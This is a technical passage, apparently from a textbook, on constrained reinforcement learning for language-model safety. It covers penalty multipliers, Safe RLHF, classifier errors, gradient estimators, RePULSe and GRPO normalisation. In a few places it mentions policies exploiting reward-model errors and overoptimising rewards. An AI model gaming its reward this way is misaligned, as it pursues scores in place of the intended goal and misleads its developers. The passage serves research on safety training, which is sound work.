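where λ, now called a multiplier, changes during training. At any given λ, the gradient in θ is the same as with a hard penalty of λ, because λd doesn't depend on θ. Each round has three steps:

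1. Draw a batch of outputs and compute v̂, the share that fails the check.
2. Replace λ by λ + α(v̂ − d), or by 0 if that is negative. The constant α sets how fast the multiplier reacts.
3. Take a gradient step on the reward minus λ for each failure.

The multiplier λ stops changing only when the violation rate equals the target, or when λ is 0 and the violation rate is below the target. A 1% violation rate requires θ = −1.33, where the density at the limit is 0.0267, so the matching multiplier is 1/0.0267, or about 37.5. The developer doesn't need to know this number in advance, because the updates approach it. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 and λ = 10, with policy steps of 0.1 times the gradient, α = 100 and exact violation rates. In the first round, the violation rate is 15.9%, so λ rises to 24.9 and θ falls to −0.50. After ten rounds, λ is 37.5, θ is −1.28 and the violation rate is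 1.1%.

A faster reaction can make matters worse. With α = 1,000, the first round moves λ to 159 and θ to −3.7, where about one output in a million fails. The multiplier then takes about seventeen rounds to fall back to zero. Meanwhile, θ climbs by about 0.1 a round, crosses the target with no penalty in force, and reaches a violation rate of 2% before λ grows enough to push it back down. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation and warns of this oscillation. The policy violates the constraint if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overly cautious if it reacts too strongly.

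The textbook also compares the basic update to integral control in engineering, since both accumulate past errors. It credits Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) with adding two terms, one proportional to the current excess and one to its rate of change. These let the penalty drop as soon as violations do, even before the accumulated total has fallen.

The violation rate v̂ is an estimate. At a true rate of 1%, a batch of 100 outputs contains no failures 37% of the time, and the standard error of v̂ is one percentage point, as large as the target. With α = 1,000, one extra failure moves λ by 10. Averaging over the last ten batches cuts the error to about 0.3 points, but the average is then based on policies about five updates old, and this delay makes oscillation more likely.

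Noise in v̂ can also bias the policy gradient. If the same batch sets λ and supplies the score-function estimate, the two are correlated, because a batch with many failures raises λ and also contains many penalised samples. In the running example, with n outputs per batch and no baseline, the average update is the same as if λ were higher by α(1 − v)/n, which is about 1 for α = 100 and n = 100. Using λ from the previous round removes this bias.

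### Constrained training of language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the scores of a reward model fitted to people's preferences between replies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) fitted a reward model to judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model to judgements of harm, with positive costs for harmful replies. It then trained the language model Alpaca-7B to maximise the average reward while holding the average cost below a threshold. It updated the cost multiplier, λ, using a moving average of the costs. The update was applied to the logarithm of λ to keep λ positive, and the policy loss was divided by 1 + λ so that a high multiplier didn't enlarge the training steps.

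For comparison, Dai and colleagues trained with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adaptive multiplier. Over three rounds of the full procedure, the share of replies that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. We can't attribute that whole drop to the multiplier, because the team also fitted new reward and cost models in each round and, in later rounds, added prompts from researchers who had attacked the previous model.

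The constraint in *Safe RLHF* limits the average cost, not the rate of violations. If nine replies cost −3 each and a tenth costs +10, the average is −1.7, which satisfies a threshold of 0 even though one reply in ten is harmful. *Safe RLHF* lowered the threshold to −3 in its second and third rounds, which leaves more margin but still sets no fixed limit on the share of harmful replies. Constraining the average of a cost that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise would limit the rate itself. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same moving-average scheme to models that also take images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later alternatives, including RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its mean.

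Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, also used multipliers, but to prevent overoptimisation of the reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday dialogues, with one automatic score for word overlap with a reference reply and another for matching its intent. Pushing either score past a certain point made the text worse on other automatic quality measures, so they used those points as thresholds. Two constrained methods kept the policy close to the original model while requiring each score to reach its threshold. Over five random seeds, both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the team had picked those weights as the best of ten runs. A third method, which maximised the same scores that it capped, did less well, which the team attributed to instability.

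Much of their practical advice concerns noise. They squashed the multipliers into the range from 0 to 1. They also used little momentum in the multiplier updates, because momentum kept a multiplier high too long after the policy met its constraint. They measured constraint violations from the rewards actually received, because the learned value estimates were inaccurate early in training and could be wrong about whether a constraint held.

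Moskovitz and colleagues also point out that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of all policies and multipliers during training, not for the final ones. Suppose a policy chooses between a safe output with reward 0 and an unsafe output with reward 1. The best policy always chooses the unsafe output if the multiplier λ is below 1, and never does if λ is above 1. A target violation rate of 10% therefore requires λ = 1 exactly, but at that value every mixture of the two outputs scores the same, so the objective doesn't favour 10% over any other rate. As a result, the multiplier can keep circling around 1 while the violation rate swings around the target. Averaging the policies would solve this in theory, but people don't deploy averages of many large networks in practice.

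RLHF usually includes a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from a reference model. This helps because each λ then has a single best mixture of the two outputs. For example, if the reference model picks them equally often and the KL penalty has weight 0.1, λ = 1.22 gives 10%. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses this kind of KL term and seeks a guarantee for the final policy by using "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next gradient.

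Some researchers would rather keep the penalty fixed. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that multipliers need continual tuning and guarantee safety only on average over training. They maximise

average reward − λ · max(0, average cost − d),

so the penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit. Their theorem bounds the violation that remains at the optimum, and a short argument shows where the bound comes from. The optimal policy scores at least as well as the best policy that respects the limit, so its penalty can't exceed its extra reward. The excess cost is then at most the range of the reward divided by λ. Pandit and colleagues state that λ ≥ R/ε keeps the excess below ε when rewards are at most R in size. If rewards can be as low as −R, the range is 2R and the argument needs twice that λ.

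In the running example with d = 1%, every λ above 37.5 makes this objective settle at exactly 1%. A plain hard penalty of 100 would lower the rate further, to 0.33%, but reduce speed too. However, the theorem describes the best policy, and gradient training may not find it. With λ = 100, a run that starts beyond θ = 3.72 still diverges. The cut-off at zero also turns noise into bias. When the true rate is exactly 1%, the excess estimated from batches of 100 averages 0.37 percentage points instead of zero. Human evaluators preferred the new method's replies to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, but the new method also used a new cost model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty.

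Capping the multiplier prevents runaway penalties, but it also limits which targets training can reach. With a cap of 20 in the running example, training aimed at 1% would stop at 2.1%. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts the multiplier to a fixed range when training Pythia-70m, a very small language model, under a harmfulness constraint.

None of these methods ensures that a finished model meets its constraint when the cost estimates are noisy. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a separate test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They hold out some prompts and train on the rest with a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then use the held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the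 procedure returns no model. They applied it to three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

The main version of Chittepu and colleagues' safety test takes its upper bound from Student's t-test, which suits continuous cost scores but would be risky for rare pass/fail violations. If all the test outputs pass, their standard deviation is zero, so the t-test puts the upper bound at zero even for a small test set. An exact binomial test needs 299 outputs without a failure to show that the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which they offer as an alternative, would need about 15,000. Whichever bound is used, the test relies on the cost model, so it can't detect harm that the cost model misses.

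### Errors in the classifier behind the penalty

In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model classified 95.6% of test replies correctly in the first round and about 85% in the two later rounds. The effect of such errors on training depends on which replies are misclassified.

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of safe outputs and misses 10% of unsafe ones, purely at random within each group. The chance of a flag is then

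0.05 + (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) v = 0.05 + 0.85v,

where v is the true violation rate. The constant 0.05 has no gradient, so the penalty's slope shrinks to 0.85 of its true value and its direction stays the same. In the running example, a penalty of 10 acts like one of 8.5, and the policy settles at 5.9% violations instead of 4.8%. Dividing λ by 0.85 corrects this.

For a multiplier method, the constant does matter. The share of flagged outputs can't fall below 5%, so if the developer sets a target of 1% flagged, λ keeps rising however safe the policy becomes. A true violation rate of 1% corresponds to a flagged share of 5.85%. The developer must know the false-alarm rate precisely, because an error of one percentage point shifts the true violation rate by 1.2 points, more than the 1% target itself.

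Errors tied to particular outputs change the direction of the gradient. In the three-output example with λ = 1, the correct gradient is (0.33, 0.03, −0.36). If the classifier flags each safe output half the time at random, the gradient becomes (0.165, 0.015, −0.18), exactly half the correct one. If it always flags output 1 and never output 2, the overall false-alarm rate is the same, but the gradient is (−0.09, 0.21, −0.12). Training then makes the best output less likely and the worthless one more likely, and no choice of λ fixes this.

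Pandit and colleagues found errors of this kind in the cost model of *Safe RLHF*. The model rated a reply unsafe at 0.80 for suggesting a locksmith in response to a question about how a character in a book might pick a lock. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Both replies are harmless but contain alarming words. Pandit and colleagues also blame the training data, for which annotators rank replies by harm. With k replies to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so a safe reply can end up with a positive cost because it lost to safer ones. Their own cost model is trained on safety labels alone and agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. They deliberately label anything with possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent, which may itself produce systematic false alarms.

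Even a systematic error doesn't always slow training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a softmax policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest case each logit changes at the rate p_i(s_i − s̄), the expression from the previous section, and most of the paper's classification of errors follows from it. If an output scores below the average, its probability generally doesn't grow, so an error that leaves its score below the average is benign unless the output was the best one. In the three-output example the false alarms did so much damage because they hit the best output.

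Errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces are also benign, because the factor p_i is tiny. The proof covers only a limited training time, and the output probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. "Benign" here refers to the average true reward, with every reward between −1 and 1. An error on a rare but disastrous reply would count as benign by this measure, so the result does not justify tolerating a classifier that misses such replies.

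Reward errors can help when the policy is likely to get stuck on a mediocre output. Suppose the best output earns 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has probability 0.5, and the rest earn −1. The average reward is −0.08, and the mediocre output's logit grows about 40 times as fast as the best one's. The policy then concentrates on the mediocre output, where gradients become very small. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre output −1 instead, its logit falls slightly and the best output's probability starts rising immediately. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even when they don't change which output scores highest. A bad output that wrongly receives a middling score can delay the policy for just as long.

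A test of this idea used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and added two formatting instructions to each prompt. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally likely at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Exceptions included cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Rewarding safety and helpfulness separately carries a similar risk if the model can already refuse easily but seldom gives an answer that is both safe and useful.

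A classifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a weak guide to how well it will train a policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the improvement with several measures of reward model accuracy. Accuracy predicted improvement better when they ignored ranking errors in which every inferior reply still scored below the policy's average, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

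## Estimating the gradient from scored samples

Once a developer has chosen an objective and a penalty, they usually have to estimate the gradient from only a batch of outputs and their scores. The score-function estimator averages R(z)∇log p(z; θ) over the batch. It gave the correct answer at one point of the running example in the first section. It is correct on average for any bounded reward, however many jumps it has, but it can require very many samples.

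### Why jumps in the reward cause no bias

The objective is the integral of R(z)p(z; θ) over all outputs, and θ appears only in the probability. If θ moves by a small amount h, the objective changes at the rate

[J(θ + h) − J(θ)]/h = ∫ R(z) · [p(z; θ + h) − p(z; θ)]/h dz.

As h shrinks, the fraction inside the integral approaches ∇p(z; θ) at every z. The delicate step is taking this limit inside the integral. The dominated convergence theorem permits it if one fixed function with a finite integral bounds the integrand for all small h. Suppose the reward never exceeds M in size, and the slope of p near the current θ never exceeds some g(z) whose integral is finite. Then the fraction is at most g(z), the integrand is at most M·g(z), and the limit is valid:

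∇J(θ) = ∫ R(z)∇p(z; θ) dz = E[R(z)∇log p(z; θ)].

The last step uses ∇p = p∇log p. R does not need to be continuous. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* adds that the output can also be discrete, because the method differentiates neither the reward nor the sample.

A language model with a maximum reply length has finitely many outputs, so the integral is a finite sum and the exchange is automatic. In the running example, the reward is unbounded because z can be arbitrarily large. The proof still works, since the tails of the bell curve shrink much faster than the reward grows. Mohamed and colleagues state conditions on the product of R and p that cover this case.

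The pathwise gradient fails at this step because, for a sample that crosses the limit, the corresponding fraction is about −10/h, and its magnitude grows without bound as h shrinks.

In machine learning, the method goes back to *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* by Williams (1992), who named it REINFORCE. He studied networks whose units draw their outputs at random and proved that if all weights share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of the expected reward.

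Williams also treated tasks in which a single reward arrives after many steps, as when a language model's reply is scored only at the end. The gradient of the reply's log-probability is the sum of the gradients for its tokens, so every token in a rejected reply receives the same penalty, including the harmless ones. Williams found learning especially slow in this setting because credit or blame is spread evenly over all earlier steps. Longer replies also make the estimate noisier. Given the text before it, each token's gradient averages to zero, so the terms for different tokens are uncorrelated and their variances add. If every token's gradient has the same variance, the sum over 400 tokens has 20 times the standard deviation of the gradient for one.

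### Baselines and the number of samples

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever θ is, so their gradients add up to zero:

E[∇log p(z; θ)] = ∫ ∇p(z; θ) dz = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a constant baseline b from every reward doesn't change the average gradient estimate, because ∇log p averages to zero. The same holds if b is random but independent of z, since the average of b∇log p is then the product of the two averages. A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, on earlier batches or on other samples, as long as it doesn't depend on the sample whose reward it adjusts.

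At θ = 0 in the running example, each sample contributes R(z)z. A sample at 0.9 contributes +0.81 and one at 1.1 contributes −9.79, so single estimates scatter widely around the true gradient of −1.42. With a constant baseline b, the variance per sample is

10.5 + (b + 4.01)².

| Baseline | Standard deviation per sample | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15 | 2,650 |
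| Mean reward (−1.59) | 4.04 | 1,630 |
| Best constant (−4.01) | 3.24 | 1,050 |

A standard error of 0.1 is about 7% of the gradient here. But even without a baseline, five samples give a lower mean squared error than the pathwise estimate's 5.85.

The best constant baseline is E[R s²]/E[s²], where s is the gradient of the log-probability. This is an average of the reward that gives more weight to outputs with a large s. In the example those include the violations, so the best constant is well below the mean reward. A badly chosen baseline leaves the estimator unbiased but adds noise, and b = +5 would raise the standard deviation to 9.6. Williams's theorem holds for every choice of baseline, so it can't be used to pick one. Williams reported from experience that an adaptive baseline, such as a running average of past rewards, could greatly speed up learning.

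The baseline can also affect where training ends. Williams discusses a learner with two actions, rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline. Its updates are unbiased, so each one favours the better action on average, but the learner still has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. Any rewarded action becomes more probable when the learner samples it, so a run of rewarded samples of the worse action can make the better one too rare to recover.

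A larger penalty makes the estimate noisier. Without a baseline, the variance at θ = 0 is

2 − 0.97λ + 0.34λ²,

so for large penalties it grows with the square of λ. Raising λ from 10 to 100 multiplies the variance by 125, and a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 333,000 samples. The gradient itself also grows, from −1.42 to −23.2, so the error relative to the gradient actually shrinks a little. The noise matters more where training settles, because the true gradient there is zero. At the resting points for λ = 10, 100 and 1,000, the standard deviation per sample is 4.3, 17 and 61. With a fixed batch and step size, a higher penalty makes θ wander further around its resting point.

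The score-function estimator can be less noisy than the pathwise estimator. Mohamed and colleagues compared the two on simple cost functions, including exp(−kx²), whose peak narrows as k increases. The pathwise estimator's variance increased with k, while the score-function estimator's could fall. The pathwise estimate uses the function's slope, so steep slopes affect it directly, whereas the score-function estimate uses only the function's value.

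### Using the other samples as a baseline

The mean reward is unknown in practice, so programs estimate it from the batch. For each sample, the leave-one-out method uses the mean reward of the other samples for the same prompt as the baseline. That mean is independent of the sample it adjusts, so the estimator stays unbiased. Suppose four replies to a prompt score 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each passing reply has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of +1/3. The failed reply has a baseline of 1 and an advantage of −1.

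If the baseline is instead the mean reward of all n samples, it includes each sample's own reward, which multiplies the average gradient by (n − 1)/n. With four samples, the average gradient is a quarter too small but points in the right direction, so a larger step size corrects it. Also dividing by the group's standard deviation has more complicated effects, which the next section covers.

A mean of a few samples is noisy. In the running example at θ = 0, leave-one-out has an equivalent standard deviation per sample of 4.49 with groups of four and 4.14 with groups of 16, compared with 4.04 for the exact mean. REINFORCE with this baseline is called RLOO.

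A baseline can depend on the sample itself if the program adds back what the baseline removes on average. In *A Fourier View of REINFORCE*, Pervez (2018) subtracts c(z) from the reward and then adds the exact value of E[c(z)∇log p]. In the running example, c(z) = −4.01 − 1.42z follows the reward more closely than any constant, and the exact correction is −1.42. This baseline lowers the standard deviation to 2.54, so 645 samples are enough for a standard error of 0.1. Without the correction, the estimate in this example would average exactly 0. Pervez notes that the DARN estimator is biased because it leaves out such a correction.

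### Rare violations

If a policy violates a safety rule once in 10,000 outputs, a batch of 1,024 contains no violation with probability 0.9999^1024, or about 90%. In those batches the penalty changes no reward, so it has no effect on the gradient estimate, with or without leave-one-out. A batch that contains one violation has an observed rate of 1 in 1,024, and its estimate of the penalty's gradient is about ten times too large. The estimates average out to the correct value across batches, so the estimator is unbiased. But estimating the violation rate to within 10% takes around 100 violations, or a million samples.

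The problem worsens as training succeeds, because a safer policy produces fewer violations and so receives fewer direct corrections. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output. Otherwise the probability falls only indirectly, because other outputs gain probability or the model generalises from similar failures. The paper also notes that with billions of queries, even a one-in-a-million failure can matter.

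Importance sampling draws outputs from a different distribution that produces violations more often. Call this distribution the proposal, q(z). Each sample then receives the weight p(z)/q(z), which corrects for how much more or less often the proposal generates it than the policy does:

E[R(z)∇log p(z)] under p = E[(p(z)/q(z)) R(z)∇log p(z)] under q.

The identity holds because q cancels inside the integral. It requires q to be positive wherever the policy's outputs contribute to the gradient.

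In the running example with λ = 1,000, 0.03% of outputs are violations at the resting point, θ = −2.46. The penalty contributes −1 to the gradient there, balancing the +1 from speed. Under ordinary sampling, the penalty term has a standard deviation of 61 per sample, so its estimate from a batch of 1,024 has a standard error of 1.9, nearly twice the size of the term itself. If z is instead drawn from a normal distribution centred on the limit, half the draws are violations, and their weights are 0.0025 at the limit and smaller beyond it. The standard deviation falls to 1.9 and the standard error to 0.06. Ordinary sampling would need a batch about a thousand times larger to match this. The speed term is better estimated from the policy's own samples, because slow outputs are rare under the new distribution and have large weights.

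We know where the violations are in this example, but in text a proposal may produce one kind of violation often and another rarely or never. Suppose half of the violations are of a kind that the proposal produces once in a million draws. Each has a weight of 50, but almost no batch contains one, so most estimates cluster around half the correct value. If the proposal never produces that kind, the estimator is biased. Weights also become erratic over long texts because each weight is a product of per-token ratios. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of nearly 14,000.

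A common remedy is to divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. This keeps every weight at or below 1 and works even when the target distribution is known only up to a constant factor. It also introduces a bias, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. With a single sample, the normalised weight is always 1, so the weighting has no corrective effect.

### Training a second model to find failures

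The method of Zhao and colleagues, RePULSe, trains a second language model as the proposal. Its target is the policy's own distribution multiplied by e^(−βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the target favours low rewards. The target therefore concentrates on bad replies that the policy is still fairly likely to give. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw replies from the proposal, weight them with normalised importance weights, and train the proposal to match the target more closely.
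2. Lower the policy's log-probability of the weighted replies, with an overall strength α.
3. Draw replies from the policy itself and apply an ordinary RLOO update.

The extra term changes the objective, so RePULSe isn't just a less noisy estimator of the original gradient. With a simpler target that contains only replies below a reward threshold, the extra term is −α∇log v on average, where v is the policy's chance of producing such a reply, before any bias from normalising the weights. This equals the gradient of a hard penalty of α/v. With α = 0.1 and a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, the penalty is 1,000, and it grows as violations become rarer. Zhao and colleagues tried this target but found it worked less well, possibly because it gives no signal when no sampled reply falls below the threshold.

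They also tried REINFORCE on the bad replies, with the mean reward of those replies as the baseline. The policy learned to give bad replies that were only better than the worst ones. A baseline applied only to selected outputs changes the direction of training, as with the survivors' mean in the second section.

The simplest experiment in the RePULSe paper trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and a list of 19 tokens, mostly swear words, defined a bad output. Because the completions were so short, the team could calculate the chance of a bad output exactly. RLOO and PPO reduced this chance quickly at first and then hardly at all, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. The average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

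Two larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. One trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct on replies of up to 20 tokens, and the other trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on replies of up to 100. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. The experiments used ten random seeds per setting for the smaller model and five for the larger. Every method had the same number of samples, but RePULSe uses half of them for the proposal, so it made half as many policy updates as the other methods.

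For the larger model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs than REINFORCE with or without a reward that punished low scores more heavily. For the smaller model, it did so where bad outputs were already rare. It also beat a version that used the policy as its own proposal, which supports the explanation that finding failures was the bottleneck. An automated attack that appends optimised text to the prompt seemed to succeed less often after RePULSe training, though that test used only ten prompts.

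RePULSe's advantage depends on training being close to convergence. The simpler methods did far better than RePULSe when they trained for twice as many passes over the prompts with weaker KL penalties, which left more room for improvement. The experiments also used small models and short replies. If a model starts with very few failures, the proposal may have little to learn from. The proposal is a model trained to produce harmful text, so a capable version would need protection against theft or release.

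### When nearly every output passes

Rare violations slow training even when the gradient is exact. Because ∇log p averages to zero, the gradient of the expected reward is the covariance between the reward and ∇log p. For each parameter, this covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the gradient must be small if the reward hardly varies across the policy's outputs.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a result about training time. Reward variance is the variance of the reward across the current policy's replies to a prompt. It should be high enough to give training a direction, whereas the variance of a gradient estimate should be low. For language models trained with exact gradients, the paper proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the average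 initial reward variance to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times lower therefore makes the lower bound on this time ten times larger. The proof also shows that a small gradient can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too.

The bound applies however accurate the reward model is. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using RLOO. They used a strong reward model in place of human judgement as the "true" reward. Five other reward models approximated it with varying accuracy, and a seventh reward ranked every pair of replies correctly but compressed the differences between their scores. The compressed reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five approximations. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the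 five approximations raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself did.

After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own replies correlated at −0.28 with the gain in the true reward. Only a handful of reward models were tested, one of them deliberately flat, so the negative correlation is not good evidence against accuracy in general. In longer runs, gains in the true reward levelled off sooner with the imitation reward models and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors.

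A hard penalty that subtracts λ from the reward of each violating output has variance λ²v(1 − v), where v is the violation rate. With λ = 1, the variance is 0.25 when half the outputs violate and about 0.0001 when one in 10,000 does. Raising λ to 50 in the rare case brings the variance back to 0.25, but about 90% of batches of 1,024 outputs still contain no violation, so the corrections become larger but no more frequent.

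The slowdown is easy to calculate for a policy with one unsafe output whose logit is the only one that moves. The penalty's gradient in that logit is −λv(1 − v), and v changes by v(1 − v) per unit change in the logit, so when v is small, it falls at a rate of about λv². Halving v then takes about 1/(λv), so going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 takes 100 times as long as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Under the −α∇log v term, v falls at a rate of about αv, so every halving takes the same time.

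Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can produce high reward variance with one policy and very little with another. A safety check that worked well for training an early version of a model may thus have almost no effect on a later version. Adding prompts that still cause failures restores the variance. If 10% of replies to an adversarial prompt fail, a group of eight contains at least one failure 57% of the time, compared with 0.08% at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But the objective is an average over prompts, so adding adversarial prompts changes it, and the model may become more cautious on ordinary prompts too. Weighting each prompt by its real frequency would restore the original objective, but it would also make the adversarial prompts' contribution small again.

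## Normalisation, clipping and KL terms in language-model training

Language-model training on scored replies rarely uses the plain score-function estimator. Most programs rescale the rewards, reuse each batch for several updates and add a term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Some of these changes affect only the gradient's length, which a different step size could undo. Others change its direction, so training maximises something other than the stated objective.

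Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the methods that Xiong and colleagues compared on mathematics problems, includes all of these changes. One update has six steps:

1. Draw G replies to a prompt and score each one.
2. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
3. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the reply's advantage, which applies to all its tokens.
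4. Multiply the advantage by each token's probability ratio, new policy over old, and ignore tokens whose ratio has already moved too far.
5. Average over the tokens in each reply, which divides by its length, and then over the replies.
6. Subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model.

| Step | Effect on the average gradient |
|---|---|
| Group mean | Scale only |
| Standard deviation | Scale only for one prompt with pass/fail rewards, otherwise direction |
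| Ratio clipping | None at the first update on a batch, direction at later ones |
| Reply length | Direction |
| KL penalty | Direction, by design, but the usual estimator also misses the intended direction |

As the previous section showed, subtracting the group mean only multiplies the average gradient by (G − 1)/G. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for pass/fail rewards. With eight replies (G = 8), the factor is 0.875 for every prompt.

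### Dividing by the standard deviation

Let q be the pass rate on one prompt, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. In a large group, the mean reward is close to q and the standard deviation is close to √(q(1 − q)). A reply with reward r therefore has the advantage (r − q)/√(q(1 − q)). Since (r − q)∇log p averages to ∇q, the update averages

∇q/√(q(1 − q)) = ∇[2·arcsin(√q)].

The equality follows from the chain rule. The derivative of arcsin(x) is 1/√(1 − x²), so the derivative of 2·arcsin(√q) is 2 · 1/√(1 − q) · 1/(2√q) = 1/√(q(1 − q)). Davis and Recht conclude that GRPO in this limit maximises 2·arcsin(√q) instead of q. The two objectives have gradients in the same direction on a single prompt, but their total gradients across many prompts differ in direction because a prompt with a 50% pass rate has a weight of 2 and one with a 99% pass rate has a weight of about 10.

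Normalising by the group's standard deviation puts extra weight on prompts with rare failures, which could help safety training, but the small groups used in practice limit that weight. With this normalisation, exact gradients and a single unsafe logit, halving a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 10 times as long as halving a rate of 1 in 100, compared with 100 times as long under a fixed penalty. In a group of finite size G, the factor on ∇q, where q is the violation rate, is the average of the group's standard deviation divided by q(1 − q). When violations are rare, almost every group with a violation has exactly one, so the factor levels off at √(G − 1). *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) builds its comparison of three training methods on the group's standard deviation.

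| Failure rate | Group mean only, G = 8 | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 0.875 | 2.65 | 100 |

With groups of eight, a prompt that fails one time in 10,000 thus gets only 1.4 times the weight of a prompt that fails half the time. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also cautions that the arcsine objective describes the limit of large groups and that groups with identical rewards must be treated separately.

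Whether the reweighting is a bias depends on the stated objective. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call it a "question-level difficulty bias" and remove the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO. *DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still weights each question by q(1 − q) and so has a difficulty bias of its own. The two claims use different yardsticks. The gradient of the pass rate can be written as

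∇q = q(1 − q)(g₊ − g₋),

where g₊ and g₋ are the averages of ∇log p over passing and failing replies. Dr. GRPO follows ∇q, so it is unbiased for the average pass rate. An objective that gives g₊ − g₋ equal weight on every question is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which Davis and Recht obtain by dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation.

With more than two reward levels, dividing by the standard deviation can change the gradient's direction even on a single prompt. In a group of two, it keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. For example, the three-output policy from the second section earns rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, and normalised pairs give an average gradient of (0.21, 0.03, −0.24) for every positive λ. The correct gradient depends on λ and is (0.33, 0.03, −0.36) for λ =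 1 and (1.41, 1.11, −2.52) for λ = 10. In larger groups the distortion has no simple formula. The same paper calculated that, with a bonus for diverse answers, normalisation would move the point where training settles by up to 0.19, and policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

### What normalisation does to a hard penalty

Suppose seven replies in a group of eight earn the same reward and the eighth earns λ less because of a violation. The violation lowers the mean by λ/8, so the violating reply is 7λ/8 below the mean. The standard deviation is √7 · λ/8. Dividing one by the other cancels λ, and the advantage is −√7, or −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. The other seven replies get +0.38 each. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula for two reward levels, in which a failure has the advantage −√(s/(1 − s)) when a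 share s of the group passes. (Some programs divide by G − 1 instead of G inside the standard deviation, which gives −2.47.)

If the other replies differ in quality, the penalty also shrinks the differences between them. The table shows a group with four successes that earn 1, three ordinary failures that earn 0 and one violation that earns −λ.

| Penalty λ | Success | Ordinary failure | Violation | Gap between success and ordinary failure |
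|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 | 1.44 |
| 10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 | 0.28 |
| 100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 | 0.03 |

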